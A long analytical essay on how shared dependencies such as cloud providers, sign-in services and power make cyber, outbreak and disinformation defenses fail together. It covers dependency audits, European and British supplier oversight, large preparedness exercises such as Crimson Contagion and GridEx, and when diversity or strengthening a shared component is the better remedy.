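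CISA breaks each function into subfunctions, then into the systems that carry them out and the assets those systems use. For "supply water", the systems include public water systems and the assets include treatment plants. To find shared dependencies, an analyst has to go further and ask which companies supply the plant with electricity, chlorine and control software, and whether they also supply hospitals. Many functions depend on more than one sector. Providing medical care, for example, relies on ten sectors besides health care, including energy, communications and water.

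CISA used the functions in May 2021, when a cyberattack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States. It warned that a long shutdown would use up the East Coast's fuel reserves, so they would not be available for other emergencies. A list of sites would have included the pipeline, but probably not the effect of a shutdown on those reserves.

### Who used the framework?

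GAO interviewed 25 officials and industry representatives who work on critical infrastructure. Seven knew about CISA's 55 National Critical Functions and supported them. Most of the others had little involvement, had not heard of the framework or did not understand its goals. Staff in one region complained that CISA had not ranked the functions, which made all of them seem equally critical. A state agency found the presentations too complicated to use.

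CISA replied that people with local responsibilities were the least likely to know the framework because it was meant to analyze risks that cross sectors or affect the whole country. That is a reasonable defense, but people with local responsibilities know which suppliers a water plant or hospital uses. CISA's 2020 update also classed nearly 40% of the functions as local. The agency accepted that it needed to connect the framework better to local work, and its parent department agreed to involve more people and write down the framework's goals.

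The framework's future is uncertain. In March 2025 an executive order called for states to take more responsibility for preparedness and for changes to the federal government's overlapping lists of functions, including the framework's 55. A year later, the policy documents needed to carry out the order were still not available, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### An audit of one outbreak alert

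An audit can also start from a single defense. For example, an imaginary hospital must warn the regional health department when it sees an unusual cluster of pneumonia. The auditor first lists what the alert requires. The laboratory must identify the cases, someone on duty must notice the pattern, and a message must reach an official who can act on it. The hospital sends the message by email, with an automated text message as a backup. The hospital's generator has fuel for two days and the health department's has fuel for one, so in a blackout the alert system would work for only one day.

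The auditor then asks the suppliers who their own suppliers are. The text-message company runs its software on a large cloud provider, which also hosts the program that the hospital's security staff use to watch for malware. The text-message company also makes hospital staff log in through the sign-in service they use for email. Both routes for the alert therefore need that service, although the hospital's contracts show two unrelated companies.

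Next, the auditor looks for other defenses that use the same suppliers. In this example, these are the hospital's malware monitoring and the health department's public corrections of false reports. The department posts corrections on its website, which needs the cloud provider and the sign-in service, but it can phone broadcasters over the mobile network instead. The auditor then removes one dependency at a time, on paper, and checks what still works.

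| If this is lost | Outbreak alert | Malware monitoring | Public corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power | Stops after 1 day | Stops after 2 days | Stop after 1 day |
| Sign-in service | Stops | Stops | Continue by phone |
| Cloud provider | Continues by email | Stops | Continue by phone |
| Email provider | Continues by text | Continues | Continue |
| Mobile network | Continues by email | Continues | Continue on the website |

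To find the smallest sets of losses that disable several defenses, the auditor first checks each row alone. A long blackout stops all three defenses, and losing the sign-in service stops two. The auditor then checks pairs of rows, skipping any pair that includes a loss already found. Losing both the cloud and email providers stops the alert and the malware monitoring, and losing both the cloud provider and the mobile network stops the monitoring and the corrections.

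The auditor repeats the search for failures that would disable all three defenses. Apart from a long blackout, the smallest set is the sign-in service and the mobile network. The next smallest is the cloud provider, the email provider and the mobile network. Engineers call such combinations minimal cut sets, because every item in them is necessary. A computer can search larger tables quickly, since even fifty dependencies have only 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three.

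A small set of losses is not always more likely than a larger one, so the auditor also needs to estimate how often each loss happens. Suppose that, apart from the grid, each dependency is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others. The hospital would then lose its alert and its malware monitoring together about 1% of the time, nearly always because of the sign-in service. Giving the text system its own login would cut this to about 0.03%, and would cost far less than replacing the email or cloud provider.

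The dependencies in different rows can also affect each other. A blackout stops many mobile masts within hours, so if the sign-in service failed during a blackout, all three defenses would stop even with every generator running. An auditor can record which losses cause others and how quickly. The entries are still only what staff and suppliers expect to happen, but an exercise can test them.

### Supplier registers in European finance

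A single hospital cannot see which other organizations use its cloud provider, but a regulator can if it has their supplier records. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, so financial supervisors can see which firms share a supplier. For services that support critical functions, the registers also cover important subcontractors.

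Supervisors used these registers to decide which suppliers to oversee directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) says they considered each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. They notified the suppliers they judged critical and let them respond before designating 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

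Britain has a similar regime for suppliers it calls critical third parties. The Treasury designates them, generally on the advice of the Bank of England and two other financial regulators. It designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies in July 2026 and added five more companies in November, including Bloomberg and a BlackRock company (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

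| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Firms' registers of technology contracts | Regulators' recommendations and talks with suppliers |
| Who designates | Three EU supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
| Suppliers designated | 19 | 9 |
| Oversight | Inspections, requests for information, recommendations | Regular assurance, tests and exercises, reports of major incidents |
| Specialist AI developers | None so far | None so far |

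The British rules are closer to an audit of the services themselves. Suppliers must test their services and carry out some exercises with customers, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA and Bank of England agree new rules for third parties*. The EU register shows more fully who uses whom. In both systems, financial firms are still responsible for managing their suppliers. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that the British regulators oversee only the services a supplier provides to finance. Their oversight began only four months before Microsoft's email service failed in November 2026, so it is too soon to judge the regime by that outage.

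The EU's main published findings so far concern incidents. According to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents*, financial firms recorded 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025. Nearly a third began with a failure at a supplier or other outside party, and about a third affected more than one country. Direct harm to customers was generally limited.

These totals do not measure how concentrated the failures were. A thousand reports could come from a thousand small faults at different suppliers, or from 20 faults that each hit 50 firms. For common-cause failure, the number of firms per fault matters most. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports the European Central Bank's view that mapping supply chains could reveal shared weak points, but quotes no estimate of how many exist.

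Neither regime covers hospitals, DNA companies or newsrooms. A government could ask them for the same kind of register and then sort all the entries by supplier. In the hospital example, that would reveal the shared cloud provider and sign-in service without anyone auditing each pair of defenses.

### Adding AI models to the map

The EU may oversee AI developers too. At a conference on December 2, 2026, officials said that specialist developers would probably meet the criteria for critical suppliers in future, but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). A bank may depend on such a developer without a contract with it if the model is inside another company's software.

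*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, July 2026) proposes a way for financial firms to include these dependencies in their existing reviews. A firm lists every AI component that each important service uses, including those inside purchased products. It then assesses how much the service needs each component and what would happen without it. The firm might switch to another model, fall back on a simpler method such as manual work, or have no alternative. Critical components with no alternative get the most attention. Shelby's example is a bank that replaces its rule-based system for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model and then shuts the old system down.

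Firms usually set a limit on how long a service may be down, but an AI model can keep responding on time while its answers get worse. Shelby's proposal would have firms also set a limit on errors and regularly test the model on cases with known answers. This is harder when the developer hosts the model and can change it without notice.

Shelby counts a backup as real only if staff still know how to work without the AI and practice doing so. For the outbreak alert, this means a hospital that uses a model to sort laboratory reports would have to keep people who can sort them by hand. Shelby accepts that one firm cannot see dependencies across a whole sector, and leaves open how to combine firms' ratings into a wider assessment. Shelby's examples are invented, so the method's cost and accuracy in practice are unknown.

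*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), which assesses whole countries, has a similar gap. It uses indicators to measure how vulnerable a society is to AI-related threats, how well it could cope with an attack and how well it is adapting. It lists indicators for cyber threats in one column and those for chemical and biological threats in another, though some vulnerability indicators, such as national income and state capacity, apply to both.

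The framework does not record dependencies between the two columns. A country could score well on both cyber incident response and health emergencies while counting the same technicians, cloud provider or generator fuel for each. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that interdependencies are hard to observe, and their preliminary trial on Australia used only public data. Listing the main suppliers and staff behind each indicator would let an analyst check for names that appear in both columns. The framework also needs a column for deception, since it covers only cyber, chemical and biological threats so far.

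### Secrecy, stale data and theft

Suppliers may not want to reveal their weak points, because doing so could embarrass them or lead to lawsuits or regulatory action. American companies have also lost the legal protection they had when discussing such weaknesses with the government. European law requires disclosure in finance, although *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU supervisors will have over American cloud companies. A hospital can make disclosure a condition of its contracts, but a small one has little power over a global supplier. Hospitals could bargain together, or a health ministry could negotiate for them.

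Maps also go out of date. GAO found that no more than 14 of the 56 US states and territories updated the federal asset list in any year from 2017, and CISA staff came across sites whose closure the states had not reported. If a map has 30 dependencies and each has an independent 10% chance of changing in a year, the whole map has about a 77% chance of still being correct after a month and 4% after a year. A map audited once a year would nearly always contain an error by the next audit, although many errors would not matter.

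Some dependencies change in minutes. Before the Microsoft outage, Teams had switched automatically to the gateway that Exchange uses, so a map drawn the previous day would have shown them on separate gateways. Auditors can allow for this by recording each service's backup route as well as its usual one.

A complete map would also be useful to an attacker. Anyone who stole the table above would know to target the sign-in service and the mobile network. Germany's lifesaving society raised a similar objection to a register of volunteers. Attackers can already find some of this information, since public internet records usually show which company handles an organization's email. Backups are harder to discover, so that part of the map needs the most protection.

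One precaution is for each organization to keep its full audit and send a central office only coded supplier names, made with a secret key that the organizations share but the office does not have. The office could count how many organizations use the same supplier without learning its name, then ask those organizations to investigate. A thief without the key could not encode the names of well-known suppliers and look for matches.

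This safer approach would make the map less useful. The map would show the suppliers that many defenses share, but not the combinations of losses that also defeat the backups, such as losing both the sign-in service and the mobile network in the hospital example. To find those combinations, the office would need the full audits. It could collect them for a few important defenses at a time, analyze them on a computer with no outside connection, and return the results only to the organizations that can fix the problem.

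## Do exercises show whether defenses fail together?

An exercise requires people to act as if a shared service had failed, whereas an audit records what staff and suppliers expect to happen if it does. People in exercises often find that the plan doesn't work. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) describes a simulated cyberattack in April 2024 in which some organizations found that their main way of communicating was unavailable and that they had no backup on record.

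An exercise can also reveal arrangements that nobody wrote down. A laboratory may cope without its reporting system because one technician keeps the clinics' phone numbers on a personal mobile, but this workaround fails when the technician is off. A cyber plan and an outbreak plan can both rely on the same press officer, and this may go unnoticed until both plans start at once.

Untested plans can delay the response to a real attack. When hackers broke into a US federal agency through a flaw in mapping software, investigators found that the agency's response plan was outdated and untested. The lack of clear procedures delayed help from outside specialists, according to Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach*.

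### Discussing a failure and causing one

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through a scenario. In a functional exercise, such as Cyber Storm, they do their usual jobs in response to simulated events while the real equipment keeps running. In a live test, someone switches off some of that equipment.

Only a live test is likely to expose a dependency that nobody knows about. In a tabletop exercise, staff at the hospital in the audit example would probably say they would send a text if email failed, and nobody would have a reason to object. In a live test, if a technician disabled the sign-in service that both channels need, the text would not go out.

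Even a live test covers only the conditions at the time. Google tested its generators in London six days before the power failure of October 2026, but the test did not reveal the flaw in the controllers, which mattered only when one feed's breaker was open and the other feed failed.

Live tests can also do harm. Netflix runs a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its servers at random, usually during working hours, when engineers can respond. A hospital can't do that to systems monitoring patients, so it has to test copies or systems it can safely lose for a while.

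Passing one test is weak evidence that a defense rarely fails, because a defense that fails half the time has an even chance of passing. To be 95% confident that a defense fails less than 10% of the time, a tester would need 29 passes in a row. At one exercise every two years, that would take more than half a century. A single exercise can still reveal a specific fault that somebody can then fix.

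### Four large exercises

The table compares two exercises about disease and two about attacks on infrastructure.

| Exercise | Scenario | Participants | What failed in the scenario | Main problems reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimson Contagion, US, August 2019 | Influenza pandemic | 19 federal bodies, 12 states, 87 hospitals | No shared service | Unclear leadership, separate information systems |
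| Cyber Storm IX, US and partners, April 2024 | Attack through cloud accounts | 35 federal bodies, over 100 companies | Security of cloud accounts | Missing backup channels, inexperienced staff in key posts |
| Pegasus, UK, September–October 2025 | Pandemic of a new enterovirus | Every government department, devolved governments, local bodies | No shared service announced | Full report due in winter 2026 |
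| GridEx VIII, North America, November 2025 | Cyber and physical attacks on the grid | More than 370 organizations | Grid equipment | Unclear rules on drones, weak emergency communications |

All the failures in Crimson Contagion, a 2019 exercise run by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), were simulated. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), HHS and FEMA, the disaster agency, tracked the simulated pandemic in different software, which made it hard to keep one national picture. Both agencies also sent briefings to the White House, so it was unclear which were official. Moving everyone to one system would reduce that confusion, but a single outage could then disrupt everyone.

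Participants also had trouble arranging for staff to work from home. A pandemic makes remote work more common, so health agencies depend more on the internet, cloud services and sign-in systems just when they are busiest. The scenario left those services running, so apart from some technical trouble at the start of one conference line, participants could assume that their calls and shared files would work.

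Exercise Pegasus simulated the emergence, containment and mitigation of a pandemic on three separate days, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th September 2025* (2025). The British government called it the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history. The exercise used a single disease, though ministers say in UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) that the lessons will apply to others.

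GridEx has come closer to testing a shared dependency. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, runs it every two years. The 2021 scenario included a widespread loss of landline and mobile service during attacks on the grid. A NERC official told Utility Dive that the exercise had tested how much power and telephone companies rely on each other.

The 2025 exercise revealed that aviation rules are a coupling factor. In one scenario, drones targeted a nuclear plant's switchyard and a transformer station. Utility Dive reports that the rules treat drones like any other aircraft, so American utilities are reluctant to stop one in flight and generally act only once it has landed. Utilities under those rules share this weakness even if they buy different equipment, so a list of suppliers would have missed it.

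### Exercises that combined threats

Other exercises have combined different kinds of crisis. Switzerland's 2014 national exercise paired a pandemic with a long electricity shortage. In 2018, Jack Voltaic, a US Army exercise series on cyberattacks against cities, simulated a combined cyberattack and hurricane in Houston. The EU's Integrated Resolve exercises simulate hybrid campaigns, in which an adversary uses several methods, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. In October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and two partners ran Event 201, a tabletop exercise about a coronavirus pandemic that included discussion of false information. CISA also held a tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with technology companies in 2024.

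None of these exercises, including the four in the table, is known to have removed one shared dependency from cyber, biological and information defenses at the same time. Somebody may have run such a test without publishing it.

### A 48-hour test without one cloud provider

A government could try this in one region, with a hospital, a public-health laboratory, the health department, a DNA company, a security monitoring center and a broadcaster. The organizers would pick the cloud provider that most of the participants use and make it unavailable for 48 hours during a simulated outbreak. Full recovery from one Microsoft fault in August 2026 took about that long. A shorter test might miss some failures, because computers can keep working for hours on stored data and logins from before the outage.

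The provider would keep running for its other customers, but technicians would block it on the computers and phones that staff use for the exercise. Patient care would stay on the normal systems. The block would miss indirect dependencies. For example, a text-message company that runs on the same provider would still work, because the block affects only the hospital's connection. The organizers would therefore have to ask each supplier whether its service would survive an outage at the provider, and switch off the service of any that could not answer. That would overstate the damage in some cases, but it would give suppliers a reason to find out.

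Participants would know the week of the test but not the hour. Events could follow this schedule:

| Hour | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The cloud provider becomes unavailable |
| 3 | The laboratory receives simulated samples from an unusual cluster of pneumonia |
| 6 | A forged health notice tells people to avoid the hospital |
| 10 | A harmless test file sets off a malware alarm at the laboratory |
| 30 | A second cluster and a second forged notice arrive, when other staff are on duty |
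| 48 | The provider returns, and staff start to clear the backlog |

The later events show whether a workaround depends on one person. If the technician with the clinics' phone numbers is at home by hour 30, the laboratory has to manage without that technician.

The forged notices could circulate on a closed system like the simulated social media platform used in Cyber Storm IX, with each one labeled as part of an exercise. After COVID-19 spread in 2020, some people claimed that Event 201 proved its organizers had planned the pandemic, so a false notice that escaped could do harm.

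Observers would keep their log on paper. For each function, they would record when it stopped, when someone noticed, what staff did instead and when it resumed. They would also record who received each call for help and for which emergency. If the hospital's network engineer got a call about the laboratory alarm while restoring the outbreak alert, the log would show that two plans depended on the same person.

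| What observers measure | Pass |
|---|---|
| Time from the suspicious samples to a warning that reaches a health official | 4 hours or less |
| Time from the malware alarm to action by a person | 1 hour or less |
| Time from the forged notice to a correction that the public can see | 2 hours or less |
| Calls for two emergencies to one person at the same time | None, unless a trained deputy is free |
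| Time when all three kinds of defense are down | None |

The region would pass only if it met every condition on both days. The limits are judgments, and participants should agree on them beforehand so that nobody can relax them afterward. The two-hour limit reflects how fast a false message can spread before officials correct it.

Exercises need a separate condition for overlapping failures because testing each defense alone would miss them. Suppose the outbreak alert is down from hour 3 to hour 7, malware monitoring from hour 0 to hour 6, and public corrections from hour 4 to hour 8. Each defense would pass its own exercise if outages of up to six hours were allowed. In a combined test, all three would be down at the same time for two hours.

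The same design could measure whether a cloud outage and an outbreak do more harm together than separately. It would need four similar regions: one with both problems, one with only the outage, one with only the outbreak and one with neither. Suppose a warning takes 1 hour with neither, 2 hours with the outbreak and 3 hours with the outage. If the delays added, the region with both would need 4 hours. If it needed 9, the combination would have caused 5 hours of extra delay. This would be evidence about S, the extra harm from simultaneous failures, whose value is mostly a guess now. Because regions differ in other ways, one round would give only a rough answer, but organizers could swap the regions' roles in later years.

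A real emergency could happen during the test, so any participant should be able to stop it by calling a phone number that does not depend on the blocked provider.

### What exercises miss

Organizers decide what happens in an exercise and when, which can affect the findings. During Cyber Storm IX, cloud companies received far fewer requests for help than expected. CISA took this as a sign that customers are slow to contact their provider, but it also noted that some organizations had not discovered a cloud incident by the end of the three-day exercise and that others may not have needed help.

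Predictions from an exercise can also be wrong. After Crimson Contagion, HHS concluded that money from FEMA's disaster fund would probably not be available in an influenza pandemic, because the law does not define such a pandemic as a major disaster. In March and April 2020, President Trump declared COVID-19 a major disaster in every state, and the fund paid for much of the response.

Senior staff may send deputies to an exercise, or not take part at all. An exercise with deputies helps show whether they would cope, but not whether a minister would approve a shutdown at three in the morning. Cyber Storm participants listed the absence of experienced commanders and executives among their single points of failure.

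Attendance at GridEx also varies. It fell from 526 organizations in 2019 to 293 in 2021, according to HSToday's *GridEx VI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks*. APPA (2025), the American association of publicly owned utilities, reports that more than 370 took part in 2025, up 48% from 2023, which implies about 250 in 2023. Attendance in 2025 was still well below its 2019 level.

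### Do organizations act on the lessons?

Many exercises leave little public evidence. GAO's *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021) counted 74 biological threat exercises involving more than one US federal agency between 2009 and 2019. GAO could get details, such as who took part, for only 42. For some of the others, the agency had never written a report or could not find one.

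GAO then analyzed 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks and found 155 problems that involved several agencies. Of these, 106 concerned coordinating the response or managing information. Such problems appeared throughout the ten years. Agencies did not routinely work together to look for patterns or underlying causes.

This does not prove that agencies ignored the lessons. GAO did not check whether they had fixed each problem, and the categories are so broad that almost any large response would have something to report in them. Still, unless someone compares the results, it is hard to tell whether a mistake is new or repeated.

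The Crimson Contagion exercise showed that the United States lacked the factories or raw materials to make enough of almost any pandemic supply, including vaccines, masks and syringes. It is often cited as a warning that the government ignored, and HuffPost, relaying a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons before COVID-19. HHS completed its report in January 2020, and no government could have built those factories in the weeks that remained. The administration could, however, have ordered masks sooner or settled which agency was in charge. The report was restricted to people who needed to know its contents, and the public got it in September 2020 through a records request.

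Britain is trying to publish more of its exercise findings. The official COVID-19 inquiry recommended regular national exercises and publication of their findings. The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* already uses early findings from the Pegasus exercise, although the full report is not due until winter 2026. Full publication could show an attacker which backups failed. Agencies could instead publish the type of failure and the repair date without naming sites or suppliers.

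Communications problems have come up after each of the last three GridEx exercises. The 2021 exercise revealed gaps in communications. After the 2023 exercise, the organizers recommended options for keeping voice and data links working, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*. Manny Cancel, who ran the program, said that lessons are no use "if we don't put them into practice", and that some participants had started to do so. The 2025 recommendations again include better communication in a large emergency, according to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*. The recommendations differ, and a harder scenario could expose new gaps even after companies had closed the old ones.

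Repeating the same failure in a later exercise would show whether a given participant had fixed the weakness. If a utility had no backup phone link in 2025, the organizers could cut its phones again at the next GridEx, which APPA expects in 2027, and see whether its control room can reach its neighbors.

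## When does more diversity help, and when does it hurt?

After an audit or exercise exposes a shared weakness, someone has to decide whether to add a different component or improve the one everybody uses. Reactor engineers have a short list of remedies for shared failures, and the table pairs each one with a step that a hospital, laboratory or health agency could take.

| Reactor remedy | What it guards against | Counterpart |
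|---|---|---|
| Put backups in separate places | A fire or flood that reaches both | A working copy of a laboratory's software and data in a distant region |
| Use different designs | A defect in one design | A tested AI model on the defender's own machines |
| Do the job by a different method | Loss of something the usual method needs | Alerts by radio, patient records on paper |
| Use separate teams | One person's mistake, made twice | Different staff set up the email and text alerts |
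| Stagger testing and maintenance | A mistake or hidden fault in every copy at once | Software updates in stages, tests on different days |

An Oak Ridge National Laboratory study for the NRC grouped diverse designs by how much their technology differs. At Sizewell in England, a computer-based system protects the reactor and an analog system backs it up. Pairing digital with analog also brings other differences, such as in manufacturer and logic. Two brands of processor differ much less. For a hospital, paper forms and radio are probably the closest equivalent to Sizewell's analog backup, because they have so little in common with a cloud service.

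The Oak Ridge researchers could not calculate how much any of these differences reduces joint failures, but they judged from qualitative evidence that the benefit was clear. Some industries outside nuclear power rely on high-quality copies of one design with no deliberate diversity, partly because of cost, weight and a willingness to accept some risk.

Staged updates are probably the cheapest remedy in the table. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of the affected computers first and noticed the crashes before going further, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But staging catches only faults that appear quickly. Microsoft took several weeks to roll out the fix that later brought down its email service, and nothing went wrong for more than three months. Staging also leaves the last customers exposed for longer when an update repairs a flaw that attackers are already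 using.

Staggered tests reveal a shared fault sooner. Suppose a hospital tests its email and text alerts every four weeks, and a hidden fault disables both. If staff test both on the same day, the fault goes unnoticed for two weeks on average. If they test them two weeks apart, the average falls to one week, provided that a failure in one channel prompts them to check the other.

Using different equipment helps little if one person makes the same mistake with all of it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety* gives the example of someone who sets a clock radio, a wind-up clock and a cell phone, and asks a friend to call as well. A power cut can't disable all of them, but the person sets every alarm for 7 p.m. instead of 7 a.m.

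### Fewer faults or fewer shared faults?

In the hospital example, each of three defenses against malicious email misses 5% of attacks, and a tenth of those misses have a shared cause (β = 0.1). The hospital could halve the faults particular to each defense, or halve β. Halving β here means that each defense still misses 5% of attacks, but the misses coincide less often. For example, if the three detectors each used different software to open files, each would still misread some files, but seldom the same ones.

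| Change | All three defenses fail | Average failures per attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51% | 0.149 |
| Halve each defense's separate faults | 0.50% | 0.082 |
| Halve β | 0.26% | 0.150 |
| Halve shared and separate faults | 0.25% | 0.075 |

Over 10,000 attacks, halving β prevents about 25 total failures, while halving the separate faults prevents fewer than one. Halving the separate faults does prevent about 670 individual failures, and halving β prevents none. The hospital's defenses are layers against one threat, so it should reduce β.

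The answer changes for a country whose three defenses guard against different threats. Suppose each defense faces one serious threat a year with the same failure rates, each failure costs $10 billion, and a failure of all three costs an extra $30 billion. Halving the separate faults saves about $670 million a year, while halving β saves about $70 million. The savings would be equal only if that extra cost were about $280 billion.

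These comparisons assume both improvements cost the same, which is unlikely. Engineers may already have fixed the easiest separate faults in a mature product, while an unnoticed shared dependency can be cheap to fix. For example, giving a text-alert system its own login costs far less than making every detector twice as good.

### How extra defenses can backfire

After the September 11 attacks, officials and experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, all of which also apply to other defenses.

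An added component may create a new common fault. An aircraft with more engines is less likely to lose them all, but more likely to have one catch fire and destroy the plane. Suppose an aircraft can fly on any one engine, each engine stops on 1 flight in 1,000, and each has a fire that destroys the plane on 1 flight in 10 million. Two engines would give 1.2 crashes per million flights, three 0.3 and four 0.4. Among guards, the equivalent of the fire is an insider who works for the attackers. Among cyber defenses, it could be a security program, such as CrowdStrike's, crashing the computer it protects.

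People may also work less carefully when they rely on each other, which Sagan calls social shirking. If a reviewer of suspicious DNA orders misses 10% of the dangerous ones, two independent reviewers would miss 1%. But if each relied on the other and missed 32%, the pair would miss about 10%, no better than one careful reviewer.

Sagan's remaining reason is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer. A hospital with a backup channel for alerts might postpone repairs to the main one. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, adds that dedicated workers get around safeguards that slow them down, such as by propping open a locked door. They could also find ways around a second login for every alert.

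Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much the result depends on the strength of these effects. In Sagan's example, one guard alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each additional guard. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

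| Number of guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considered multiplying more plausible, since many sites around the world employ many guards and their managers evidently do not think that effectiveness falls to zero at six. Bunn also suggested that extra guards might make each one more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. A larger force could also have two people present for critical tasks, so that one insider could not act alone.

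Neither had data on the size of these effects. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated Sagan's ideas on a computer. In the simulation, insiders made security worse as the number of guards grew, and shirking added to the problem. Overcompensation alone did not reverse the gains from adding guards, but it left the system more vulnerable to insiders. The simulation shows that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but it doesn't establish that real guards behave this way. Bunn recommended measuring the effects in exercises with mock attackers. A DNA company could do something similar by hiding test orders among real ones and comparing how many its reviewers catch when they work alone and in pairs.

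### One well-maintained product or several?

The best-known argument about diversity in computing began in September 2003 with *CyberInsecurity*, a report by seven security experts on the dominance of Microsoft Windows (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). The experts argued that backup computers protect against random faults but not against a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) if the backups have the same flaw. They wanted governments to prevent any operating system from running on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government itself. They thought enough trained people could protect unique targets, such as the computers that handle emergency calls.

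Critics replied that diversity is expensive and requires scarce expertise. In *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange with Geer, Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardize their fleets to save money, even though one design defect could ground every plane. Mike Gunderloy, in ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004), doubted that a company's staff could secure eight kinds of web server and five databases better than one of each. He also noted that Apache ran more websites than Microsoft's web server but had not suffered similar worms, so popularity alone could not explain the attacks on Microsoft's.

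Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later agreed with some of this criticism in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). Computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and updates, which helps explain why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also argued that two products are little better than one, and that a single system secured by experts is far safer than two run by less expert staff.

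A second product can also give attackers another way in. Suppose each operating system has a 10% chance of a serious attack in a given year. A hospital that uses one system has a 10% chance of losing every computer. If it splits its computers evenly between two systems with independent flaws, the chance of losing all of them falls to 1%, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 19%. The expected share of computers lost is 10% either way. If staff had to divide their expertise between the two systems, and this raised each system's risk to 15%, the expected share lost would also rise to 15%, although the chance of losing everything would still be only 2.25%.

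If diversity halved β, the hospital's three email defenses would be less likely to all fail, as long as each missed fewer than about 9% of attacks, instead of the original 5%. At 9%, the chance of total failure would be back to its old level, and the hospital would have nearly twice as many individual failures to deal with.

Weak layers are least useful against a skilled attacker. OscarD (2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that such an attacker may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort, so one highly secure layer would be better. If three layers each stop a skilled attacker 10% of the time, independently, the attacker gets through 73% of the time, compared with 20% for a single layer that stops 80% of such attacks.

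The two sides of the Windows debate were partly discussing diversity at different scales. The critics were mainly concerned with diversity inside one organization, where each extra product needs its own experts, while the 50% limit applies to a whole industry. Half of a region's hospitals could run one operating system and half another. Each hospital would need expertise in only one, and a worm that attacked only one system could not stop all of them. Airlines already work like this to some extent. When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, airlines that flew Airbus planes kept flying. For hospitals, the benefit depends on whether the unaffected ones have room for the others' patients.

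The later CrowdStrike crash supports both sides. Apple and Linux computers escaped it, which fits the 2003 report's argument, but so did more than 99% of Windows computers, because they did not run CrowdStrike's security software. Limiting any one operating system's share would not have addressed the more important coupling factor, which was that software.

### A rule for choosing

Defenders should diversify where a shared dependency is likely to fail, its loss would be hard to reverse and staff can keep a fallback working in practice. Otherwise they should strengthen the shared part, for example with spare capacity, better staff and staged updates. In numbers, a fallback is worth having if

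f × H × k > C

where f is the chance per year that the shared part fails, H the harm that later repairs cannot undo, k the chance that the fallback works and C its yearly cost, including any new faults it introduces. If f is 5%, H is $50 million and k is 80%, the fallback is worth up to $2 million a year. If nobody practices with it and k is only 20%, it is worth $500,000.

The product matters more than any one factor. Cryptography may be unlikely to fail in a given year, but a failure would do so much harm that a second scheme could still be worth adding. The estimate of f also has to include deliberate attacks, which accident records tend to understate.

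| Shared part | Likely to fail? | Hard to reverse? | Practical fallback? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cloud provider | Yes, usually for hours | Only for urgent work and lost data | Only for a few functions | Strengthen it, and back up those functions |
| One DNA-screening database | Omissions are likely | Yes, once DNA has shipped | Yes, an automatic check | Keep it, and add a different kind of check |
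| One alert system | Yes, in a long blackout | Yes, if a warning arrives late | Yes, radio | Diversify |

Most work on a cloud provider can wait until the service returns, so running everything on two providers is rarely worthwhile. Suppose a hospital's provider is down for 18 hours a year, and a rarely practiced copy on a second provider takes over successfully half the time, saving 9 hours a year on average. If the automatic switch between them causes one 10-hour outage that year, the hospital is worse off. This risk is real, since the automatic switch that moved Teams onto Exchange's gateway contributed to Microsoft's email outage. A better use of the money is to spread the work over several of the provider's regions, keep a copy of essential data elsewhere, and send outbreak warnings and malware alarms by a route that doesn't depend on the provider.

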